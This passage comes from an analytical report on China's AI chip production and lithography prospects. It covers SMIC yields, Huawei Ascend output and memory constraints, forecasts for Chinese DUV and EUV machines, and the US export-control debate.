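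SMIC's next manufacturing process, N+4, should raise transistor density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects SMIC not to get past a 5 nm equivalent this decade, because it cannot buy EUV machines and Chinese replacements are unlikely by then. TSMC's chips would remain about twice as dense throughout.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

SMIC does not publish its defect rate, but an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre shows how much die size matters. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm², and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². With the yield formula introduced earlier:

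- 665 mm² die: e^(−0.2 × 6.65) = 26%
- 400 mm² die: e^(−0.2 × 4.00) = 45%

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies. About 21 of those would work, enough for 10 or 11 of the 910C chips. The same wafer has room for 143 of the smaller dies, and 64 would work, enough for 32 of the 950 chips. Even though each 950 has only 60% as much silicon as a 910C, Huawei gets 1.8 times as much working silicon from each wafer with the smaller dies. If the defect rate were half as high, it would get only 1.4 times as much.

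The true defect rate may be higher. Epoch AI assumes, as an example, that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone processor, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, 35% of the 950's dies would work.

### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 33,000 wafers at 32 chips per wafer, or 2,800 wafers a month. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need about 5% of the 2026 capacity for these chips. Patel's team used similar reasoning to conclude that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck.

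Other reports describe a much tighter supply. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7 nm capacity as a more immediate limit than China's ability to design chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity and told customers to expect higher prices. That figure includes SMIC's older processes, so it is weak evidence of how fully its 7 nm capacity is used.

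The estimates differ because they assume different numbers of advanced wafers from SMIC and different numbers of good dies per wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims for a fivefold increase in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm. This implies that it started from 20,000, less than half the estimate by Patel and colleagues. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the yield would fall to 14%, and the Ascend 950s alone would need almost half of those 20,000 wafers. Phone processors need the same wafers, and they are more profitable for SMIC because they are small, so a larger share of them work.

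Huawei is also building its own factories, which may eventually make more chips than SMIC's advanced lines. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. However, new capacity takes time to increase sales. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make from a blank wafer, while TSMC needs about three months for a similar process.

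### Memory is the tighter limit

Running a language model has two stages, and the second depends more on fast memory. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's weights again for each token.

The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. Reading a model that filled the memory would take 80 milliseconds, which limits the chip to at most about 12 decoding steps a second. The 950DT has the same logic dies but can read its 144 gigabytes of memory at 4 terabytes a second, which allows about 28 steps. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR mainly for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

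According to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), Huawei presented the 950's memory as HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops. In a photograph that appears to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and in early 2026 CXMT could make LPDDR in volume but was producing very little HBM.

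CXMT has made slow progress since then. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that people familiar with the plans expected limited production of HBM3E to start by the end of the year. Only 20–30% of the output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

Stacking explains how yields can be so low. If a stack has eight layers and works only when every layer does, CXMT's 25% yield means that each layer succeeds about 84% of the time (0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25). SK Hynix's 70% yield requires a success rate of about 96% per layer. CXMT is therefore only about 12 percentage points behind on each layer but gets about a third as many good stacks. At the same success rate per layer, its yield would fall to about 12% with twelve layers, which the largest stacks use.

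The willingness to produce at such yields is good evidence that memory is the tighter constraint. Reuters also reports that Chinese chipmakers buy HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or TSMC's services.

The shortage is already affecting customers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supplies. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, which is half the number Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026.

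### How much Huawei owed to foreign parts

Much of Huawei's earlier output was designed in China but used dies made by TSMC. Huawei used front companies to get TSMC to make more than 2.9 million Ascend dies in breach of the export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one die each. For 2025 they expected 805,000, including 653,000 of the two-die 910Cs. The chips for both years needed about 2 million dies in total, so the diverted TSMC dies could have supplied all of them, though Huawei also used some SMIC dies.

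The memory came mostly from South Korea. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American controls took effect, and Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them. The United States announced the controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in between. A 910C uses eight stacks, so those shipments were enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei's total Ascend production in 2025.

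Smuggling continued after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe distributors that packaged HBM with nonworking chips so the memory could enter China as part of a finished product. Epoch AI estimates the volume from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, but calls the result highly speculative.

About 510,000 of the Ascend chips expected in 2026 still use foreign memory, and they provide about 43% of the total compute of that year's Ascends. The stockpile of foreign memory should run out this year. From 2027, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle.

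### Where the larger production figures come from

Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that SMIC's logic dies would allow Huawei to make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. Because of that assumption, the estimate does not directly contradict Epoch AI's 1.5 million. With the memory they expected China to have, Patel and colleagues forecast only about 300,000.

That forecast now looks too low. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI thinks enough of the stockpile remained for another 280,000 chips, and that half of Huawei's production now uses the slower memory. The HBM shortage did less damage than expected because Huawei redesigned its chip to use this memory instead.

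The table shows how the answer for 2026 changes with the assumptions. The last row uses 60,000 wafers a month, 0.2 defects per square centimetre and no losses in packaging.

| Assumption | Ascends | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Chinese HBM and low-bandwidth memory | 990,000 | 500,000 | 2% |
| Foreign memory as well (Epoch AI's median) | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 4% |
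| Unlimited memory (Patel and colleagues) | 5 million | 4 million | 17% |
| Unlimited memory and all of SMIC's 7 nm wafers | 23 million | 12 million | 50% |

The scenario in the last row is unrealistic because Huawei would have to stop making phones and every other Chinese chip designer would lose its supplier. But it shows that with enough memory, Huawei would be far less outmatched, even using SMIC's weaker process. The HBM controls of December 2024 may therefore have reduced Huawei's compute in 2026 by more than the lack of EUV machines has, at least if SMIC's capacity is as large as Patel and colleagues think.

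### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei plans to double the computing power of its chips with each generation. In September 2025 it scheduled the Ascend 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028. A year later it moved the 960 forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) lists the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the 960DT, the training version, is due three quarters early, and that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand.

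Launching a chip sooner does not increase the supply of memory for it. Huawei's 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three times the capacity of the 96-gigabyte 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship this year. If the 960DT has twice the computing power of the 950DT, each gigabyte of HBM will support a third less compute. The new chip will be better for its users, but as long as memory limits production, it could reduce the total compute Huawei produces.

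The doubling depends on packaging. The 970 has to be four times as fast as the 950, and denser transistors provide only a factor of 1.2. Most of the remaining gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. If all of the remaining gain came from this, a 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as a 950, and a wafer that now makes 32 chips would make about 10. SMIC's capacity could then become a bottleneck again, even if CXMT solved the memory problem. Each package would also contain more parts that could fail.

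Even if Huawei meets its targets, the 970 will only come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier. Nvidia's B300 has about 7 times the 4-bit speed of Huawei's current chip, and Nvidia's best chips in 2027 will have about 17.5 times that speed.

### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI separates Nvidia's lead into the amount of working HBM each company gets and the compute it pairs with each gigabyte. These figures count only Ascends with Chinese HBM:

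| Nvidia's lead | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the lead in total compute. The lead in memory shrinks because CXMT is expected to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later, with better yields. But Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, so the main bottleneck moves from memory to the performance of each chip. By 2028, Huawei would make almost 1 million H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia almost 100 million.

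Bandwidth may be the fairer measure for decoding, which makes up much of the work of serving customers. On that measure, Huawei would produce about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028 instead of 1%.

Both percentages are probably too low as forecasts of what Huawei will make, because they leave out chips without HBM, which make up half of this year's output. Epoch AI found no other such chips on Huawei's published roadmap, but Huawei has since announced the 960PR. If that chip also uses low-bandwidth memory, Huawei could again produce several times as much compute as its HBM supply alone would allow.

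Two of Epoch AI's assumptions about timing cut the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI treats CXMT's wafer figures as the rate reached at the end of each year, and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip. These assumptions seem reasonable for a factory that is expanding fast. They make less difference to the estimates for later years, when growth slows.

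Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be at most 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028, but about as much compute as the entire United States had at the end of 2025. Export controls could therefore keep China far behind in relative terms and still leave it with enough domestic chips, within four years, to train and run systems well beyond today's best.

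### Linking more chips together

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that each can send 900 gigabytes a second to any of the others, even when all are sending at once. Outside the rack, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes a second. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips in the same way, at 400 gigabytes a second each. According to Tom's Hardware, it uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system.

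The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips but cannot maintain full speed between all of them. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group and connects eight groups. Neighbouring chips have fast links, but data for a distant chip passes through shared connections that may be congested. It may therefore arrive more slowly than Huawei's advertised rate of about 1 terabyte a second per chip in each direction, which is how fast a chip can send data into the network.

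This design suits mixture-of-experts models well. These models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. When the experts are spread over thousands of chips, each chip stores and runs less, and the messages between chips are very short. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, though Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge their performance.

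Linking chips makes better use of them but does not increase the supply. All the 950DTs expected in 2026 would fill about 39 SuperPoDs. AsiaOne reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said the company's largest clusters could support a million processors. A cluster that size would take two-thirds of the Ascends that Huawei makes this year.

Huawei's immature software also remains a weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. By April 2026, DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on Ascends, so the software has improved, at least for running finished models. Tom's Hardware puts the number of developers using the software at more than four million, whereas Wang counted 5,270 who are active each month.

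### Stacking logic

Huawei's long-term answer to its density problem is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers can fit up to twice as many in the same area. Signals can also take a short vertical route instead of a long one across the chip. Huawei is starting with phone processors, and reports that its first folded one, in 2026, has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 54% more than the previous model.

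Folding a chip design across two stacked dies is much harder for AI chips than for phone processors. An Ascend AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and the heat has to escape through the stack. Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone dies work, two joined at random will both work 49% of the time. With the same density of defects, an 800 mm² die works 12% of the time, and two joined at random both work about 1% of the time. Testing dies before joining them would avoid much of this loss, but the bonding can also fail.

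Huawei plans its first folded Ascend, the 990, for 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic two years earlier, in its Feynman generation, with layers made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Feynman would have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times the density of the Ascends Huawei plans for 2028. In its phone processors, Huawei is aiming for 400 million per square millimetre in 2031, which it compares to a 1.4 nm process.

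China has the experience and equipment to attempt this. Its packaging companies have decades of practice, and the memory maker YMTC already uses the same kind of copper bonding to join layers of storage chips. Most of the machines needed for a two-layer stack, including bonders from EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands, are also free of export controls. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year.

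## When could China make its own lithography machines?

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, though only a handful. A government laboratory in Shenzhen also has an EUV prototype that generates light but has not yet produced a chip. Most forecasters do not expect Chinese EUV at commercial scale before the late 2030s. Their dates for DUV range from 2028 to 2038, mainly because they define success differently.

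### Why the machines are hard to copy

An EUV machine has roughly 100,000 parts, and the hardest to make come from fields with little in common. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that people who worked on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. Anyone copying the machine has to master each field separately and then make the parts work together.

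The light source has to be powerful because the mirrors absorb most of its light. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of EUV light, so after ten mirrors less than 3% is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). With a weak source, each wafer needs a longer exposure, so the machine prints fewer wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts the output of ASML's production sources at roughly 600 watts. The source also has to run continuously without spraying tin onto the nearest mirror.

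Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics in ASML's newest EUV machine contain around 65,000 parts and take a year to produce. Developing them took 25 years and over 10 million working hours, equivalent to fewer than 250 people working full-time throughout. A determined government could easily pay for that labour. The development time would be harder to shorten, because engineers have to build and measure one mirror before they know how to make a better one.

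The stage holding the wafer positions it to within a nanometre and corrects itself 20,000 times a second. This precision matters most in multipatterning. ASML's best immersion machine keeps the misalignment between passes, called overlay, to 2.5 nm while printing 330 wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware reports that in December 2025 the Chinese government ordered a machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's oldest lithography company, with an overlay of 15 nm, nearly the width of a wire in SMIC's N+3 process (about 16 nm). Nobody would print such wires with this older type of machine, but the order gives some idea of what SMEE can reliably deliver.

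Factories also need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records the pattern, and a machine called a track that applies and develops it. Four Japanese companies hold 72.5% of the market for 193 nm resist, and Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the immersion kind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Tokyo Electron sells about 90% of all tracks and every track used with EUV. A factory with Chinese lithography machines would still be vulnerable to export controls if it needed Japanese resist.

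Even a complete machine needs years of adjustment using factory data like ASML gets from its customers. To provide that data, a chipmaker has to work out whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from some other step. Chinese chipmakers had little reason to do this with an inferior machine while they could buy ASML's. An executive told Nikkei Asia that one client's SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in the factory.

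### Turning ASML's history into a forecast

AI Futures Project released its forecast in June 2026 with the publication The Substrate. It covers two milestones: Chinese immersion DUV machines making 7 nm chips, and Chinese EUV machines making 5 nm chips. Both require large-scale commercial production.

The forecast uses two methods. The industry method takes the date when China started and adds the time the global industry took to get from its first efforts to the milestone. The product method starts with the old ASML machine that most resembles China's latest one, then adds the time ASML and its customers needed to get from that machine to the milestone.

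| Milestone and method | How long it took elsewhere | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV, industry | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 27 years | SMEE's first machine of that type, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product | ASML's 2007 machines to its first one suited to 7 nm (2015): 8 years | Prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
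| DUV, product | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018): 11 years | Prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | First commercial research group (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020): 23 years | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | The same 23 years | Start of a serious effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to 5 nm production (2020): 12 years | Prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
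| EUV, product | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to 5 nm production (2020): 14 years | Prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The full ranges are therefore 2032–2038 for DUV and 2037–2044 for EUV. They show how much the answer depends on the choice of dates, and are not confidence intervals. Confidence intervals would be hard to calculate because only ASML has ever developed a commercial EUV machine.

The DUV dates are probably a little too late. ASML's customers didn't make 7 nm chips in 2010 partly because the industry first had to work through several larger nodes, with new transistor designs and better etching at each one. SMIC has already done much of this work and makes 7 nm chips on ASML machines, so it could put a good enough Chinese machine to use faster than TSMC did with ASML's. This applies less to EUV, because chipmakers spent years waiting for ASML's EUV machines to become reliable.

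### Why China could be faster or slower than ASML

AI Futures Project gives several reasons to expect earlier dates. China knows which approach works, so it can skip xenon, which ASML tried in its light source before settling on tin. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML more than once. The government has also made lithography a target of its $48 billion chip fund, whereas ASML's suppliers had to justify each investment commercially.

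Engineers may be the most useful resource China can take from ASML. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes former ASML engineers working in Shenzhen under false names. Two people with knowledge of the project said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from lithography machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus when they succeed. Experienced hires helped China earlier in chip manufacturing, when Liang Mong Song and a group of engineers who had worked at TSMC and Samsung turned SMIC into a serious foundry.

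The arguments for later dates are mostly about the toolmaker's suppliers and the chipmakers that test its machines. ASML's suppliers included Zeiss and Trumpf, which already led their fields, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories. ASML also tested its machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. China's SMIC has less experience, and its low yields leave fewer good wafers for tests. Export controls on etching and measuring equipment also make testing harder. One late part can hold up the whole machine, so spreading money over hundreds of suppliers may not help much if the mirrors aren't ready.

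China is also pursuing alternatives to ASML's design. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, which Tom's Hardware says would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around. In Hangzhou, officials announced a machine that draws circuits with an electron beam. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that such a beam draws the pattern point by point, which is far too slow for mass production. The accelerator could eventually matter, but it is still far from printing a wafer.

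AI Futures Project lists these considerations but doesn't give an adjusted date. The reasons to expect an earlier date and the reasons to expect a later one could roughly cancel out. The case for an earlier date looks stronger for DUV, because China owns hundreds of working machines it can study and its chipmakers already know the process.

### Do the machines of July 2026 refute the forecast?

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion DUV machines. Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which had taken in teams from SMEE and the Huawei-linked startup Yuliangsheng. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell more than 8% in a day. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted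 the news with the AI Futures Project's forecast from about a month earlier.

The programme may be moving faster than planned. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. By September, Financial Times sources expected Yuliangsheng to produce 12 by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The two counts may overlap, because reports disagree about how the companies are related.

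None of this refutes the forecast, which was about making 7 nm chips at commercial scale. Chinese chipmakers are testing the new machines on simpler chips and still rely on ASML for production. Reports that the machines can reach 7 nm through multipatterning are weak evidence on their own, because any good immersion machine can do that in principle. Whether enough of the chips work depends on overlay, which is how accurately the machine aligns each pattern with the ones beneath it, and no overlay figures for the Chinese machines are public.

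The forecast had already assumed that Yuliangsheng would begin mass production in 2027 with a machine like ASML's NXT:1950i, which first shipped in 2009. ASML needed six more years to ship a machine suited to 7 nm, and TSMC began 7 nm production nine years after the 1950i. Adding six and nine years to 2027 gives 2033–2036, the same range as the product method. The July news brings the forecast forward by about a year, to 2032–2035, if China reached that stage in 2026.

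Comparing the number of machines with ASML's makes the programme look less important than it is. ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year, so five would be 4% of its output. But a few machines can print a lot of AI chips. Suppose a 7 nm wafer needs 30 immersion exposures, and a Chinese machine manages 100 an hour and works half the time:

- **One machine:** 100 × 365 hours = 36,500 exposures a month, enough for about 1,200 wafers.
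- **Twenty machines:** about 24,000 wafers a month, more than eight times what Huawei needs for this year's Ascend 950s.

If they were precise enough, the 20 machines planned for 2027 would provide several times the capacity needed for Huawei's AI chips. Memory and phone chips would need many more machines. The obstacle for AI chips is the machines' quality, which a year of production will not necessarily fix.

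The machines also depend on foreign parts. TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* says Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss projection lenses, though Zeiss insists it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders suggested the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. That market may supply enough for a few dozen machines, but hardly for hundreds. Other critical parts come from Japan, which could stop supplying them.

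In November, SMEE said Chinese suppliers provided more than 90% of the key components in the front-end machines it was bringing into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That percentage means little if the remaining parts include the lens. SMEE also has a poor record. It built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but never achieved lasting sales. CSIS warns that Chinese companies and local governments have strong incentives to exaggerate because good news brings recognition and funding from Beijing.

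Evidence from factories would be more convincing. If SMIC sold large numbers of 7 nm chips made on Chinese lithography machines before 2030, with yields close to those it gets on ASML's, the forecast would be clearly wrong.

### From EUV light to EUV chips

China has reached the first of three stages in developing EUV lithography, where the task is to generate the light. The next two are printing a working chip and printing millions of them at a tolerable cost.

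The Shenzhen prototype has produced EUV light since early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor because the team made it many times larger than ASML's machine to get more power. Reuters reports that it contains parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Its main weakness is its optics, since the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

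Langdao Silex, a startup from Tsinghua University, showed a second light source at an industry fair in Shanghai in October 2026. Staff at the stand said that 90% of the parts were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away, according to 上观新闻's *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts the light source's output at just over 15 watts, about a fortieth of ASML's 600. ASML's EUV machines print roughly 200 wafers an hour, so with 15 watts they would print about five.

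Langdao also gets little light from each watt of laser power. Its product page, as quoted in EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), lists a 1,000-watt laser, which implies an efficiency of about 1.5%. At that rate, 600 watts of EUV would take a 40-kilowatt laser. Other Chinese groups are further ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that one, under the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, has reached an efficiency of 3.42%, against the 5.5% or so that a commercial source needs. Another, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has produced about 100 watts with a different method. (The figures may not all refer to the same point in the machine, so the comparison is rough.)

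The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Even then, most of the work needed for production at scale would remain. In 2008, AMD and IBM used an ASML demonstration machine to print one layer of a working test chip, 12 years before EUV production at 5 nm. At ASML's pace, a first Chinese chip in 2030 would lead to production at scale in 2042. China will probably be faster, because it already knows that EUV works, while ASML had to find that out.

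Ahn Jin-ho, who specialises in EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China could demonstrate a homegrown system once, but is unlikely to have one capable of high-volume manufacturing within ten years (The Star, *China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, 2026). Ahn also suggests that China may publicise its prototypes to persuade other governments that export controls are pointless (Jo, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, 2026).

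A complete ASML EUV machine in China would make copying much easier. In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that Washington believed one could be operating there (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML denied it and supplied a list of its EUV machines, which showed 314 in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China (快科技, 2026, *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆*). ASML services these machines constantly, so a customer would struggle to hide a missing one for long. Parts from retired machines are easier to lose track of.

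China would still have to scale up production after its first commercial machine. ASML expects to deliver about 65 EUV machines in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). If ASML then delivered 80 a year, the world would have roughly 1,200 by the start of 2038, when China might be installing its first few. China would need far fewer to supply its own AI industry, but it would still need dozens. ASML took years to get from its first production machines to 44 a year.

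### What other forecasters expect

The investment bank UBS judged China's progress from patents on light sources and lasers. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that UBS puts China about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, close to the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Patents are an uncertain guide, because a company can patent a laser long before it can build one that runs reliably for a year.

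In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. AI Futures Project points out that ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 even if production at scale begins ten years later. The group finds forecasts from the RAND Forecasting Initiative and the prediction site Metaculus useful, but thinks they depend too much on wording. For example, one Metaculus question is about a "fully functional" EUV machine, and a single prototype might be enough to settle it.

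| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Machines in high-volume production, 2028–2031 | No viable alternative to ASML before about 2036 |
| SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | 7 nm chips at scale, 2032–2038 | 5 nm chips at scale, 2037–2044 |

The three forecasters' predictions are mostly compatible. China could have a reliable DUV machine for 28 nm chips in 2029, print its first EUV chip in 2030, make 7 nm chips at scale on its own machines in 2033 and reach EUV production around 2040.

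ASML and Zeiss also expect China to need a long time. ASML's Fouquet said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV leaves China 10 to 15 years behind, and the head of Zeiss's chip business called 15 years a reasonable estimate for Chinese EUV (권, 2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*). Both companies know the technology better than any outside forecaster, but they also have investors to reassure. Fouquet gave the same range in 2024, so either China has gained no ground in two years or the estimate was never very precise.

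### How much could AI speed up the work?

ASML developed EUV with almost no help from modern AI, so a forecast based on its history doesn't account for any speedup from AI. AI Futures Project considers this a large source of uncertainty. AI agents can already help write the millions of lines of code that lithography machines run on. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster.

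The gain depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose EUV production would otherwise take 12 more years, until late 2038, and AI makes part of the work ten times faster. If the steps follow one another, the new total is:

years = 12 × (1 − p + p/10)

Here p is the share of the time that AI can speed up. If p is a quarter, the work takes 9.3 years and ends in 2036. If p is half, it takes 6.6 years and ends in 2033. If p is three-quarters, it takes 3.9 years, but a share that high looks hard to achieve without robots and automated factories. A set of mirrors may still take months to polish. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into an Ascend chip, so engineers can run only one or two tests a year that require finished chips. They can check alignment much sooner by measuring a single printed layer.

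A quarter to a half seems a reasonable guess for the next few years, which would bring Chinese EUV machines forward by about three to five years. Weaker suppliers could cancel out some of that gain. China's compute shortage probably wouldn't, because a few thousand engineers using AI need only a tiny share of the country's chips, and Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. AI that is good at hacking could also make it easier to steal ASML's designs.

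ASML would benefit from the same AI tools, so China might still be far behind the best machines. But China doesn't need to match ASML to escape the controls, only to make machines good enough for its own chips. If AI advances fast enough to turn a short American lead into a permanent one, it will probably also shorten the time China needs to replace ASML.

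## Do export controls speed up China's substitutes?

Denying China a product gives Chinese companies a reason to replace it. Selling the product weakens that reason and may keep the buyer dependent, but it also makes the buyer stronger. The United States faces this dilemma with AI chips and with the machines that make them.

### The case for selling chips

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, argued for years that American companies should compete in China. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, describe the strategy that Huang and David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, defended. The United States would earn money by selling China older chips and keep its best chips,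 while Chinese companies went on building their AI with American software.

Software matters most here. A company that writes its programs for Nvidia's CUDA has to adapt and retest them before it can move to Huawei's chips. Programmers who stay on CUDA also don't find the faults in Huawei's software.

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the American market alone is too small to pay the high cost of developing each generation of chips. On this view, lost Chinese sales mean less American research and more revenue for Huawei. ITIF would still keep chipmaking machines from China, because it thinks they are much easier to control than chips.

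### The case for denial

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) agrees with ITIF about the machines but not about the chips. In its account, Huawei can sell everything it makes because shortages of machines and memory limit its output. American chips sold in China therefore add to Chinese compute without displacing Huawei's sales. If Huawei ever had chips to spare, Beijing could find buyers for them by restricting imports.

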